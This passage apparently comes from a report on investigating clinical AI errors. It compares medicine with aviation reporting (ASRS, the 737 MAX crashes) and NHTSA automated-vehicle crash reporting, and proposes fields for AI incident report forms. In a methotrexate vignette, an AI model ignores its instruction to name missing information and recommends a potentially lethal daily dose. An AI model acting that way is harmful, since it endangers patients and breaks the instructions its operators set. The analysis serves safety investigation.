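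After that, investigators run the product with the AI off, or substitute a correct output. The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for the 12 missed brain bleeds. Some products can't run without the model, and experts may disagree about which output is correct. The experts who decide on the correct output shouldn't know what happened to the patient, because a faint bleed is much easier to see once someone has pointed to it.

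The last step is to work out what the user would have done without the AI, which no software can reconstruct. A log may show that the AI's window was open for eight seconds, but not whether the doctor read it. Asking the doctor months later is unreliable, especially if there is a lawsuit. A note the doctor wrote before the AI's output appeared would be much better evidence.

Failing that, investigators can show the case to similar doctors, choosing at random which of them see the AI's output. The over-reliance experiments use the same method. However, doctors who know they are being tested may examine the case more carefully than they would at the end of a shift.

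### The AI Morbidity and Mortality framework

Surgeons have long reviewed deaths and complications at morbidity and mortality conferences to learn from each case rather than punish anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar reviews for errors and near misses involving clinical AI.

The review starts with an intake form that a clinician can complete without technical knowledge. It covers the tool, the clinician's role, the prompt, the output, what a safe output would have been, and the actual or potential harm. Investigators add the model version and settings, where the data came from, and whether logs exist. They can finish a review without these details, but should record any missing ones as a weakness the hospital may need to fix.

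Reviewers then classify the case in four parts. In one of the framework's examples, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who is new to a clinic asks for a refill of 10 mg of methotrexate daily, as printed on her pill bottle. Her old records list the 10 mg dose but not how often she takes it. Patients take methotrexate weekly for arthritis, and a daily dose can kill. The AI, Claude Opus 4.7, recommended the daily refill.

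| Part | Meaning | Methotrexate example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What exposed the weakness | Incomplete records and a bottle that said "daily" |
| Mechanism | How the AI or workflow created risk | The AI accepted the bottle's instruction and missed a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | How it affected care | A recommendation that could cause severe harm if followed |
| Corrective action | What the hospital should change | An automatic check on methotrexate frequency; a pharmacist's review of risky refills |

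Mui and colleagues look for every point at which risk entered or spread, instead of making what they call the "false choice" between blaming the AI entirely and blaming the clinician entirely. This is clearly the right approach for prevention, since an automatic frequency check would stop a mistaken daily prescription whether the error came from the AI or the clinician. But a hospital deciding whether to keep the tool also needs to know if the harm would have happened without it, and none of the framework's fields covers that.

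Two reviewers applied the classification to five cases and agreed on all 20 parts, but this is weak evidence that the framework is reliable. The reviewers share initials with two of the framework's four authors, so they may have tested their own framework, and agreement among the Liverpool tool's developers carried over poorly to other people. The cases were short vignettes, each with one obvious error and no conflicting testimony or missing logs. The categories are open-ended descriptions, and the published table gives only one wording for each, so readers can't see how closely the reviewers' own answers matched.

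The 20 classifications are also not independent, because reviewers who agree on the mechanism of a case will probably agree on the remedy. The reviewers fully agreed on all five cases, but reviewers who fully agree on only 55 percent of cases would get that result about one time in 20. Mui and colleagues call for testing with other reviewers and institutions.

### Four findings in one case

Nobody was harmed in the methotrexate vignette, but suppose the doctor had signed the refill and the woman had been hospitalized three weeks later with mouth sores and low blood counts. To conclude that the AI's error caused this, an investigator must establish separately that the output was wrong, that the doctor saw it, that it changed what the doctor did, and that what the doctor did caused the harm.

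The output was wrong by any reasonable standard. The model's instructions told it to name any missing information that its recommendation depended on. The prompt stated that the records gave no frequency, and the model did not mention the gap. A replay could show whether this was a fluke. If 40 of 50 runs recommend the daily dose, but nearly all of them raise the alarm when the line about the bottle is removed, the bottle probably misled the model. (A correct output can harm people too, like the normal heart rhythms shown to people having heart attacks, so a "no" here would not clear a product.)

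Reviewers can use the logs to judge whether the doctor saw the AI's output before acting. If the doctor signed the refill at 10:41 and the recommendation appeared at 10:42, the recommendation could not have influenced the refill. If the recommendation appeared first, the doctor probably saw it but may not have read it.

The third finding is the hardest. The patient had asked for a daily dose and had a bottle to support her request, so the doctor might have agreed without any AI. Suppose investigators randomly divide 60 similar doctors into three groups and give them the same case:

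| What the doctors see | Doctors who refill the daily dose |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8 of 20 |
| The AI's actual recommendation | 14 of 20 |
| A correct warning from the AI | 2 of 20 |

The wrong advice made the mistake more common, but many doctors made it without AI. The wrong advice led to six more refills than no AI, and a correct warning led to six fewer.

Raters can use the Naranjo scale as designed for the fourth finding, because methotrexate is a drug. The reaction is well known (+1), it followed the drug (+2), it improved when she stopped taking the drug (+1), doctors ruled out other causes (+2), and blood tests confirmed it (+1). The total is 7, which makes the drug a "probable" cause. Nobody would give her the daily dose again as a test, but the instructions in LiverTox let raters answer "yes" for re-exposure if the link is well known and a test would be unethical. A "yes" adds 2 points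 and makes the drug a "definite" cause. Two careful raters could easily disagree about whether to add those points.

Even a definite score would only show that methotrexate made her ill. If she was still taking pills from the old bottle, the refill did not cause her illness. A correct warning might still have saved her, because the doctor would have told her to stop taking the old pills daily. The pharmacy's records and a count of the remaining pills would help show which pills she took.

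### From group risk to one person's case

The doctors' answers can be turned into a probability that the AI changed this doctor's decision. The formula is the one epidemiologists use for the probability of causation:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The relative risk (RR) is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. If 30 of 1,000 patients come to harm with an AI tool, compared with 20 of 1,000 similar patients without it, the relative risk is 1.5. About ten of the 30 harms are extra, so if nothing distinguishes the 30 patients, each has a one-in-three chance of being someone the AI harmed.

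A relative risk of 2 gives a probability of exactly 50 percent that the AI caused a given patient's injury. An American plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, so some judges have looked for a relative risk above 2 when the main evidence comes from group studies. This rule is crude because it treats all the injured patients alike. With a relative risk of 1.5, none of them could win on that figure alone, even though the AI harmed a third of them. All of them could win if the relative risk were 3, including the third who would have been hurt anyway. Evidence about the individual, such as a log or a replay, can raise or lower the probability.

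In the methotrexate case, doctors who saw the AI's advice were 1.75 times as likely to refill the daily dose as doctors without AI, which gives a 43 percent probability that the advice changed the decision. They were 7 times as likely to refill it as doctors who saw a correct warning, which gives a probability of 86 percent. The same case can therefore fall below or above the 50 percent line depending on the baseline. The estimates are also imprecise because each group had only 20 doctors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk of 1.75 runs from about 0.95, which is compatible with no effect, to 3.2, which would give a probability of 69 percent.

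Doubt about the other findings lowers the overall probability. If there is a 90 percent chance that the doctor read the advice and an 80 percent chance that the refill caused the illness, the probability of the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.43 × 0.8, or 31 percent.

The formula depends on several assumptions, including that the groups are comparable. Random assignment ensures this here, but device reports don't. In the earlier example where less skilled surgeons did most of the AI cases, the crude harm rates were 4.3 percent with AI and 2.8 percent without it. The formula would give the AI a 35 percent chance of having caused each injury, although it made surgery safer for both more and less skilled surgeons.

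The person must also resemble the group in which the risk was measured. The risk of bowel obstruction was 37-fold three to seven days after a first dose of RotaShield, which implies a 97 percent probability that the vaccine caused a given case in that window. An infant who fell ill two months later would need a different figure.

The formula assumes that the product only ever adds harm, which is the assumption most likely to fail for AI. If the brain-bleed example had 12 misses with the tool and 20 without it, the relative risk would be 0.6 and the formula would give a meaningless negative number, even though the tool caused three of the misses. When a product both causes and prevents harm, the formula gives only a minimum. The totals of 20 and 12 are consistent with the tool having caused anywhere from none to all of the 12 misses. Having other radiologists read those 12 scans with and without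 the tool would narrow the range.

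## What aviation and road-vehicle reporting record about automation

In the methotrexate case, investigators might have only the doctor's memory as evidence of whether the AI's advice changed the prescription. Air crash investigators usually have a recording of what the automation and the pilots did, and companies that make automated cars must at least report whether the system was on. Even with this evidence, both industries find it hard to establish how much the automation contributed.

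### Why pilots report their own mistakes

ASRS depends on pilots admitting errors, so they need protection from punishment when they report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licenses, funds the system, but NASA runs it. Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report to punish the person who filed it. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the FAA has not found another violation in the previous five years. The violation still goes on record. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so ASRS mostly collects close calls.

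Analysts with aviation experience read the reports and can phone the reporter to fill gaps of the kind that device reports leave open. They then return the slip with the reporter's name and contact details, and remove clues such as the airline and the exact date from the published account. Once the name is gone, nobody can ask the reporter another question or match the report to the aircraft's data recorder.

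ASRS analysts can code automation in several ways. They can list the autopilot or flight computer as the part involved, "human-machine interface" as a human factor, and an automatic warning as what alerted the crew. The human-machine code is useful because it covers cases where a pilot misunderstood a system that was working as designed, which a device manufacturer might call user error. None of these codes distinguishes a trained model from ordinary software, so anyone looking for AI has to read the narratives.

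NASA warns against calculating rates from the reports. They are voluntary, nobody investigates most of them, and a count gives only the minimum number of times something happened. The protection from penalties probably skews the sample further. A pilot has a strong reason to report straying from an assigned altitude, which a controller can see on radar, but much less reason to report an autopilot that briefly does something odd without breaking any rule.

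### What 737 MAX pilots could not see

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The next month, two American pilots reported to ASRS that a 737 MAX had pitched nose-down shortly after takeoff, just after the crew engaged the autopilot. Both said the crew disconnected the autopilot and resumed the climb, and neither could identify the cause.

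After a second crash in March 2019, some news coverage linked these reports to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. It followed rules written by engineers and was not a trained model. It worked only with the autopilot off, so it is unlikely to explain a descent that began when the autopilot came on. One of the two pilots had engaged the autopilot early to keep MCAS from activating.

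Another pilot complained to ASRS that crews were flying the MAX without adequate training or documentation. This complaint was much closer to what investigators later found, but a search for unexpected nose-down movement would have missed it. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed before the Lion Air crash, so they could hardly have named it in a report.

Searchers recovered Lion Air's flight data recorder within days. It showed that the sensor on the left side of the nose had read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the right. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so it reacted to the high reading as if the aircraft were about to stall and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly and lost control of the aircraft.

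The recorder also held data from earlier flights, one of which comes close to showing what would have happened without MCAS. The night before the crash, the same aircraft flew with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS pushed its nose down then too. That crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer and landed safely. The aircraft was flyable once MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer, which is strong evidence that MCAS was a cause of the crash. But the crew's response evidently mattered as well. The captain of the earlier flight did not mention in the maintenance log that the crew had switched off the motor or that the stall warning had been continuous, so the next crew did not learn how serious the fault was.

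Indonesian investigators needed other evidence to explain why this had happened. They traced the sensor to a repair shop in Florida that had miscalibrated it. They also found that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly, without allowing for the many alarms a bad sensor would set off. The crew had also coordinated poorly. The investigators' final report lists nine contributing factors, and a database with one field for the cause could have recorded only one.

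The second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people after MCAS again acted on a false sensor reading. Ethiopian investigators attributed the reading to an electrical fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no regulatory power, thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Both agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, because the flight recorder showed it, but the recordings did not settle their other disagreements. Both countries had a stake in the findings, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the FAA had certified the American aircraft.

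### The Standing General Order

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. In May 2026 the order applied to 106 named manufacturers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

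| | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
| Report by the 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | None |

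NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement. The company must report what it has heard, from any source, before verifying it, and faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. These requirements are stricter than the device rules, which usually give manufacturers 30 days to report.

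The 2025 amendment, in force since June 16 of that year, narrowed the order. It introduced the $1,000 threshold, ended most duplicate reporting by companies involved in the same crash, and dropped a one-day deadline. Companies no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. Totals from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable.

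The amended order runs for three years from April 2025. In May 2026 NHTSA rejected requests to change it, including proposals to collect data on mileage and near misses, and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. The agency described the order as an early-warning mechanism that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

### Who files the most reports

Electrek (2026) combined NHTSA's files in July 2026 and counted 3,763 driver-assistance crashes involving Teslas, about 85 percent of the industry's total. There were 1,043 in 2025 and 826 in the first half of 2026. The reporting criteria narrowed in the meantime, so they can't explain the increase.

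More driving could explain the rise in Tesla crashes, just as more operations could explain the rise in TruDi reports, but AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* notes that Tesla publishes no mileage figures that outsiders can audit. (Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, or FSD, are Tesla's driver-assistance products.) *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analyst's post, argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. It counts 950 Tesla crashes with air bag deployments from January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier.

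City driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of FSD miles over roughly the same period, according to Motorhead, and city streets are harder for the software. The same problem arises when surgeons use an AI tool for more difficult operations. The shift to city driving can't account for the whole increase, though, because highway crashes with air bag deployments also rose by 160 percent. Total mileage is still missing from the comparison, and the only figures for it come from Tesla.

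Tesla's 85 percent share is even weaker evidence that its cars are worse than other companies'. A manufacturer has to report only the crashes it knows about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars transmit crash data almost immediately, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. If one manufacturer learned of 95 percent of its crashes from its cars' data and another learned of 10 percent of its crashes from customers, the first would file about 90 percent of the two companies' reports even if both had the same number of crashes.

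The probability that a crash is reported varies much less among driverless taxis, because a company that operates its own fleet will usually know when one of its cars has crashed. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an independent tracker, matched 2,686 driverless-taxi reports to known fleets, the latest of them for crashes in July 2026.

### What the 30-second rule catches

The engagement rule identifies crashes that happened while the automation was on or had just been on. It can't show whether the automation made a difference, and in many cases it probably didn't. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a study for NHTSA, examined 1,493 automated-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60 percent of the crashes where the system was engaged at impact. In 97 percent of rear-end crashes,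 the automated vehicle was the one hit from behind.

In a typical report from September 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when a car hit it from behind, and a passenger said they were hurt. Waymo reported that its system was engaged, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) gives other examples from the reports, including a driver who reversed out of a parking space into a stationary automated car.

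Software can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. Espeland also describes passengers who opened a door on the traffic side and had it hit by a passing car. The software had determined where the vehicle stopped. Automated cars might also brake more abruptly than human drivers expect, which would make the driver behind look responsible for a crash that the software helped to cause. If that were common, automated cars should be hit from behind unusually often.

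Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tested this for Waymo's driverless cars and found the opposite. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40 percent less often per mile than they hit cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's overall rate of crashes serious enough to report to police was 68 percent lower. For this comparison, the researchers had to get mileage from Waymo and read each crash narrative to decide whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 percent of the crashes clearly or possibly met that standard. The researchers consider the method unsustainable as the number of reports grows.

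Investigators can estimate how many coincidences to expect, much as they do for vaccines. Suppose drivers of one car model use its driver assistance for 30 percent of their driving and have 1,000 serious crashes. If the system had no effect and drivers used it at random, about 300 of those crashes would happen with it on, and a few more would happen within 30 seconds of a driver switching it off. A count of 450 would be a signal that the system might be causing crashes. A count of 200 would be only weak evidence of safety, because drivers may use the system mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The data collected under NHTSA's order can't support this rough comparison because companies do not report the crashes in which the system was off.

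At 65 miles an hour, a driver covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, and in that time could switch the system off, change roads and hit something for unrelated reasons. NHTSA defends the 30-second window by arguing that drivers need time to take over and may be confused about whether the system is still on. The crash data support having some window, since in Wiacek's analysis the system was off at the moment of impact in about 9 percent of the crashes of cars and other light vehicles.

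In 156 rear-end crashes that happened while the system was driving with a human safety driver in the seat, the automated vehicle was never the one that hit the vehicle ahead. It was in six of the 21 that happened after the safety driver had deliberately taken over. Under a rule based only on who was driving at impact, all six would be attributed to the safety drivers. They may have caused some of these crashes by taking over badly. But people tend to take over when the software is about to make a mistake, so some of the crashes probably began with a software error.

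Companies can also report automation as "engaged" when a human was driving. Motorhead found five crashes of Tesla's robotaxis that the company had filed as "verified engaged", although the narratives showed that a remote human operator was steering. In four of them, the operator took over after the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. A yes-or-no field cannot record that a human was driving because the software could not continue.

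This is known only because those narratives are public. Tesla used to mark its robotaxi narratives as confidential, which Electrek says made it impossible to tell minor crashes caused by other drivers from serious failures of the system. The company has since refiled the reports with the text visible. But for its customers' cars, ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge* puts the share of redacted narratives at 99.9 percent for the year to mid-June 2026. That November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioned how much the public could learn from redacted records about the deaths in those crashes. Companies can also ask to withhold the automation version, which an analyst would need to find a bad update.

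### From 16 crashes to a recall

Despite these faults, the order can work well as an alarm. Avride, which operates automated cars in Texas, had 16 reported crashes that caused at most a minor injury. That count would mean little alone, but NHTSA noticed that the cars repeatedly changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for them, and it opened an investigation in May 2026. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because software before a certain version could change lanes or merge without keeping a safe distance, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

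Avride had argued that its incidents per mile were steadily declining. That may well have been true, since a company's software can improve overall while one dangerous behavior remains. The repeated pattern was more informative than the rate. NHTSA could see the pattern because the reports described each car's movements, and it could demand more data from the company once it suspected a problem. A radiology report that says only "missed finding" would have given the FDA less information.

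### What medicine could copy

Recording is the easiest feature to transfer to medicine. An AI product could save its input, output and version for each patient at little cost, and an investigator could then replay the case instead of guessing. The Lion Air recorder was especially valuable because it included flights that ended safely, which could be compared with the crash. A hospital that kept records only of injuries could not make that comparison.

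Engagement status would be useful too, but a 30-second window makes sense only for AI that acts immediately, such as software that issues alerts during surgical navigation. For an AI that gives advice, "engaged" could mean that the software ran, its answer appeared on a screen, or a doctor read it. The robotaxi crashes with remote operators suggest that companies will interpret a vague term in their own way.

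Manufacturers file more than a million device reports a year, too many for independent investigators to examine them all. For now, a small team modeled on the NTSB might be enough to handle the serious cases involving AI, since Reuters found only about 1,400 reports on AI devices in almost five years. Its workload would grow if hospitals became better at noticing AI errors. The team would need the power to demand logs from manufacturers. The manufacturer's engineers could still help interpret the data, as Boeing's did, without writing the conclusion.

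Protecting reporters is harder in medicine than in aviation. The FAA can offer pilots leniency because it is the agency that would punish them. The FDA has no comparable penalty to waive because it does not license doctors, who have more to fear from malpractice suits and state medical boards. Congress would have to provide the protection. Removing identities as thoroughly as ASRS does would also destroy evidence, since an investigator needs to know the hospital and the time of the event to find the right log. A medical version could collect the log first and remove the identifying details afterward.

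The largest difference is that patients are usually ill before the AI is involved, and no reporting system can remove that difference. Airline passengers are not expected to die on an ordinary flight, so when an aircraft crashes, investigators need to explain only the crash. When a patient dies after an AI tool misses a brain bleed, a perfect recording can prove that the tool missed it and that the radiologist relied on the result, but it can't show whether the patient would have survived with earlier treatment.

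## What a report form must ask to reveal AI failures

Investigators can use a recording of what an AI did only if they can find it, but FDA device reports have no fields for the recording's location, whether the AI was on, or what it displayed. The 12 fields in the form below would fill these gaps, and a doctor could complete the human part without knowing how the software works.

| Field | What it helps tell apart | Who can supply it | Effect of a false or blank entry |
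|---|---|---|---|
| AI function involved | AI faults and faults in the rest of the product | Reporter, from the maker's list | Broken handles count against the AI, or AI errors disappear into "software" |
| Whether it was on | Harm while using the AI and harm while using a product that contains it | Software | A default of "on" makes coincidences look like AI failures |
| Model version and last update | A bad update and an old fault | Software | The old version's failures count against the new one |
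| Input reference | A model error and a bad scan | Software | Nobody can replay the case |
| Output and stated confidence | A wrong answer and a correct one that misled someone | Software | Investigators have to rely on memory |
| What the user saw and did | An error the user followed and one the user ignored | Software for the screen and clicks, reporter for the rest | Readers assume that the user, or the AI, was to blame |
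| User's role and experience | The AI's effect and the user's inexperience | Reporter, hospital records | Beginners' mistakes look like AI failures |
| Expected output | An avoidable error and a case no tool could get right | Reporter, then an independent expert | Hindsight makes every miss look like an error |
| Harm | Injuries and near misses | Reporter | A death filed as a malfunction may get no individual review |
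| How someone found the error | More errors and more checking | Reporter | An audit of old scans looks like a sudden failure |
| Log reference | Accounts that investigators can check and those they can't | Software | The vendor may delete the evidence before anyone looks |
| Certainty about the AI's role | A suspicion and a finding | Reporter first, investigator later | Readers count guesses as causes |

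The list of functions should use the names on the screen, such as "artery labels", because few surgeons know which functions contain a trained model. The maker knows and can mark them. To compare products, regulators would also need shared categories, and they could borrow the codes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It has separate codes for AI that processes images and video, AI that processes text, and generative AI, among others. The codes are for deciding which inspection bodies may assess which products before sale, but a maker could also attach one to each function.

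Besides "on" and "off", the second field needs the choices "switched off shortly before the harm" and "running, but nothing displayed". The version field needs two numbers, one for the model and one for the software around it, since a vendor can update either alone. The update date should be the day the hospital installed the release, not the day the vendor published it.

A report form needs separate fields for the software's output and what the user saw, because a product can display a correct output badly. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that gives a patient's diabetes risk as log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A value of 1.4 would mean a risk of about 80 percent, but a busy doctor could read it as 1.4 percent. The software's records would show no error, so investigators would learn of the misreading only from the doctor.

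The expected output may be a clarifying question or a refusal, both of which Mui and colleagues count as safe. In the methotrexate case, a safe output would have pointed out the missing dosing frequency. A rough range such as "fewer than 10 operations with this tool" is enough to describe the surgeon's experience, and an exact count might identify them.

### What existing and proposed schemes include

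The FDA already requires reporters to give certain identifying details if they have them, including the model number, the serial or lot number and the unique device identifier, a code on the product's label. For standalone software that customers download, this code is supposed to include the version number, which helps when the product is a radiology tool. But the code on a surgical machine would normally identify the machine, not a software release that the hospital installed later.

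Two proposals from 2026 go further. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose five "gates", or checkpoints, for the safe use of AI in hospitals, and the last lists what an AI incident report should contain. Mui and colleagues propose an intake form for hospital case reviews, but they don't intend the form as another reporting channel.

| Field | FDA device report | Sebin and Karaman Sebin | Mui and colleagues |
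|---|---|---|---|
| AI function | No | Product and intended use | Tool or model |
| Whether it was on | No | No | No |
| Version | Sometimes, in the device identifier | Yes | Investigators add it |
| Input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output | Free text only | Yes, with its uncertainty | Yes |
| User's response | Free text only | Yes, with the action that followed | Yes |
| User's role | Yes | No | Yes |
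| User's experience | No | No | No |
| Expected output | No | No | Yes |
| How someone found the error | No | No | Yes |
| Logs | No | No | Investigators add them |

None of the three has a field for whether the AI was on or for the user's experience. These omissions are serious because an analyst needs the first to recognize coincidences and the second to account for skill. Sebin and Karaman Sebin's scheme, which nobody has yet tested in practice, includes some items that the 12 fields lack, such as corrective action, recurrence and, where possible, the number of exposures. The maker could add corrective action and recurrence in a follow-up, but a doctor filing a report cannot know how often other people used the product.

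Babic and colleagues propose reports that don't depend on an injury. Every three months, a maker would tell the FDA if it had significantly updated its training data or if the conditions of use had substantially changed. One concern is concept drift, a change in how patients' characteristics relate to the outcome. This could happen if a hospital managed its intensive care queue with a tool tested on general admissions. Another is covariate shift, in which only the mix of patients changes, as when a glucose monitor developed on obese younger men is used by older men who are not obese. Makers would also compare pairs of similar patients to check that the model gives them similar results.

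The quarterly updates would make the version field more useful. Injury reports might show that failures began with version 4.2, and the maker's update might show that 4.2 was the first version trained on scans from a new group of hospitals. But three months is a long time for a product that changes monthly, so a short notice with every release would be better. Makers also may not know that a hospital has started using a tool on different patients. Babic and colleagues acknowledge this problem and agree that "substantial" is vague. They suggest that makers report too much rather than too little when in doubt.

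The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, offers a shared format for reporting AI incidents of all kinds, called the Common Reporting Framework. It could help a regulator in one country recognize a fault first reported in another, but a format broad enough for chatbots and hiring tools is unlikely to have a field for artery labels. The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which uses a machine learning model to find incidents in news reports, according to Bommasani and colleagues. News stories seldom give a model version or log number, so the monitor is more useful for alerting investigators to a case than for helping them explain it.

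### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link to the system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

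A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health or certain other harms, according to the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025). The word "indirectly" matters for medical AI, which often harms patients through a doctor's decision. But because causation is part of the definition, a provider that concludes its AI played no part has nothing to report. This keeps coincidences out of the system but lets the provider decide which incidents are coincidences. Under this rule, HeartFlow might never have reported its false negative, which it blamed on an analyst. The American standard is probably easier to meet, because it requires only that a device "may have been" a factor.

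Article 73 has better rules on evidence. A provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. It must investigate, and during the investigation it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This should protect the model version an investigator needs for a replay, although the wording does not clearly cover a routine update that overwrites the old version.

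For AI in medical devices, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A skin-cancer tool that raised more false alarms for patients of one skin color might be covered if the disparity amounted to unlawful discrimination. If the same tool missed a cancer and the patient died, the maker would report the death under the EU's separate rules for medical devices. Most injuries like those in American device reports would therefore not be reported under Article 73.

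The act required the European Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025, but that autumn the Commission was still consulting on a draft and a reporting template. It wants both documents to align with the OECD's work. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. These examples suit AI better than the American definition of a malfunction, which rests largely on the maker's own specifications. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026.

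Article 73 took effect on that date, but it may not yet apply to any medical device. On July 27, 2026, the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk AI, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. The postponed rules now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the act, such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by then are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Makers of medical AI therefore seem to have no duty to report under Article 73 until August 2028, and the duty will at first cover only new or significantly redesigned products.

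### One navigation error on the form

Suppose a surgeon uses a navigation system while removing polyps from a patient's sinuses. An AI function labels the arteries on the CT scan, and the system sounds a warning when an instrument comes within 3 millimeters of a label. No warning sounds, and the instrument cuts a small artery.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI function | Artery labels and warning | Surgeon |
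| Whether it was on | On | Software |
| Version and update | Model 4.2, software 7.1, installed nine days earlier | Software |
| Input reference | CT scan number; patient has had sinus surgery before | Software, surgeon |
| Output and confidence | Position of the artery label; 91 percent | Software |
| What the user saw and did | Labels displayed, no warning; surgeon saw a clear path and advanced | Software, surgeon |
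| Role and experience | Surgeon; over 200 sinus operations, fewer than 10 with this system | Surgeon |
| Expected output | Label 4 millimeters closer to the midline, and a warning | Independent radiologist |
| Harm | Bleeding; two extra nights in hospital | Surgeon |
| How someone found the error | Bleeding during the operation | Surgeon |
| Log reference | Log number; hospital saved a copy the same day | Software |
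| Certainty | First report: suspected. Follow-up: output wrong, contribution likely | Surgeon, then investigator |

For the follow-up entry, engineers replay the scan through version 4.2 and get the same misplaced label, while version 4.1 puts the label over the artery. They also find that the system tracked the instrument accurately. The instrument could therefore touch the artery while still 4 millimeters from the label, too far away to set off the warning.

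This is good evidence that the AI gave a wrong output, but it doesn't show whether version 4.2 is worse in general or just happened to fail on this scan. The surgeon also might have cut the artery even with a warning.

### What 50 reports could show

Suppose the maker receives 50 reports of arterial injuries during operations with this system. Records of use show that version 4.2 was installed for 40 percent of all operations, that the labels were on in 60 percent, and that 20 percent of patients had had sinus surgery before. Engineers run all 50 scans through both versions, including scans from operations with the labels off. Here are three invented sets of results:

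| Among the 50 reports | Version fault | Training problem | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels were on | 48 | 47 | 31 |
| Version 4.2 was installed | 43 | 21 | 19 |
| Patient had had sinus surgery before | 11 | 38 | 10 |
| Version 4.2 mislabels the artery | 42 | 40 | 3 |
| Version 4.1 mislabels the artery | 3 | 39 | 3 |

If the AI had nothing to do with the injuries, about 20 of the 50 should involve version 4.2, and the number would usually fall between 13 and 27 by chance. The first column shows 43, far outside that range. The replay strengthens the case because version 4.1 labels nearly all of the same scans correctly. Going back to 4.1 should prevent most of these errors.

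Returning to the earlier version would not help with the results in the second column, because both versions fail on nearly the same number of scans. Most of the patients had had sinus surgery, which removes some of the bone that normally serves as a landmark, and the model probably learned from too few scans of such patients. Until the maker retrains it, surgeons could switch the labels off for these patients.

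In the third column, the reports match the general pattern of use, and the labels are nearly always right. The injuries as a group look like ordinary surgical complications. But the AI may still have contributed to the three injuries with wrong labels, so each needs its own investigation.

Errors could depend on both the software version and the patient's surgical history. If the maker had retrained the model for version 4.2 on data that left out patients with earlier surgery, the errors would cluster in those patients, but only with the new version. An analyst would find this by counting errors for each combination of version and surgical history.

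Missing version numbers can make a software version look faulty when it isn't. Suppose 50 injuries are all coincidental, and 20 of them involve version 4.2, which is used in 40 percent of operations. If reporters have heard complaints about the update, they might fill in the version for 80 percent of the 4.2 cases but only 20 percent of the others. The analyst will then see 22 reports with a version number, and 16 of them, or 73 percent, will name 4.2. Software that always recorded the version would prevent this mistake.

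### Burden and fewer reports

The most obvious objection to a longer form is that fewer people would complete it. Suppose a short form brings in 100 reports, 10 with a version number, and a long form brings in 60 reports, 54 with a version number. The long form is much better for finding a bad update, but one of the 40 lost reports might have described a failure nobody had imagined.

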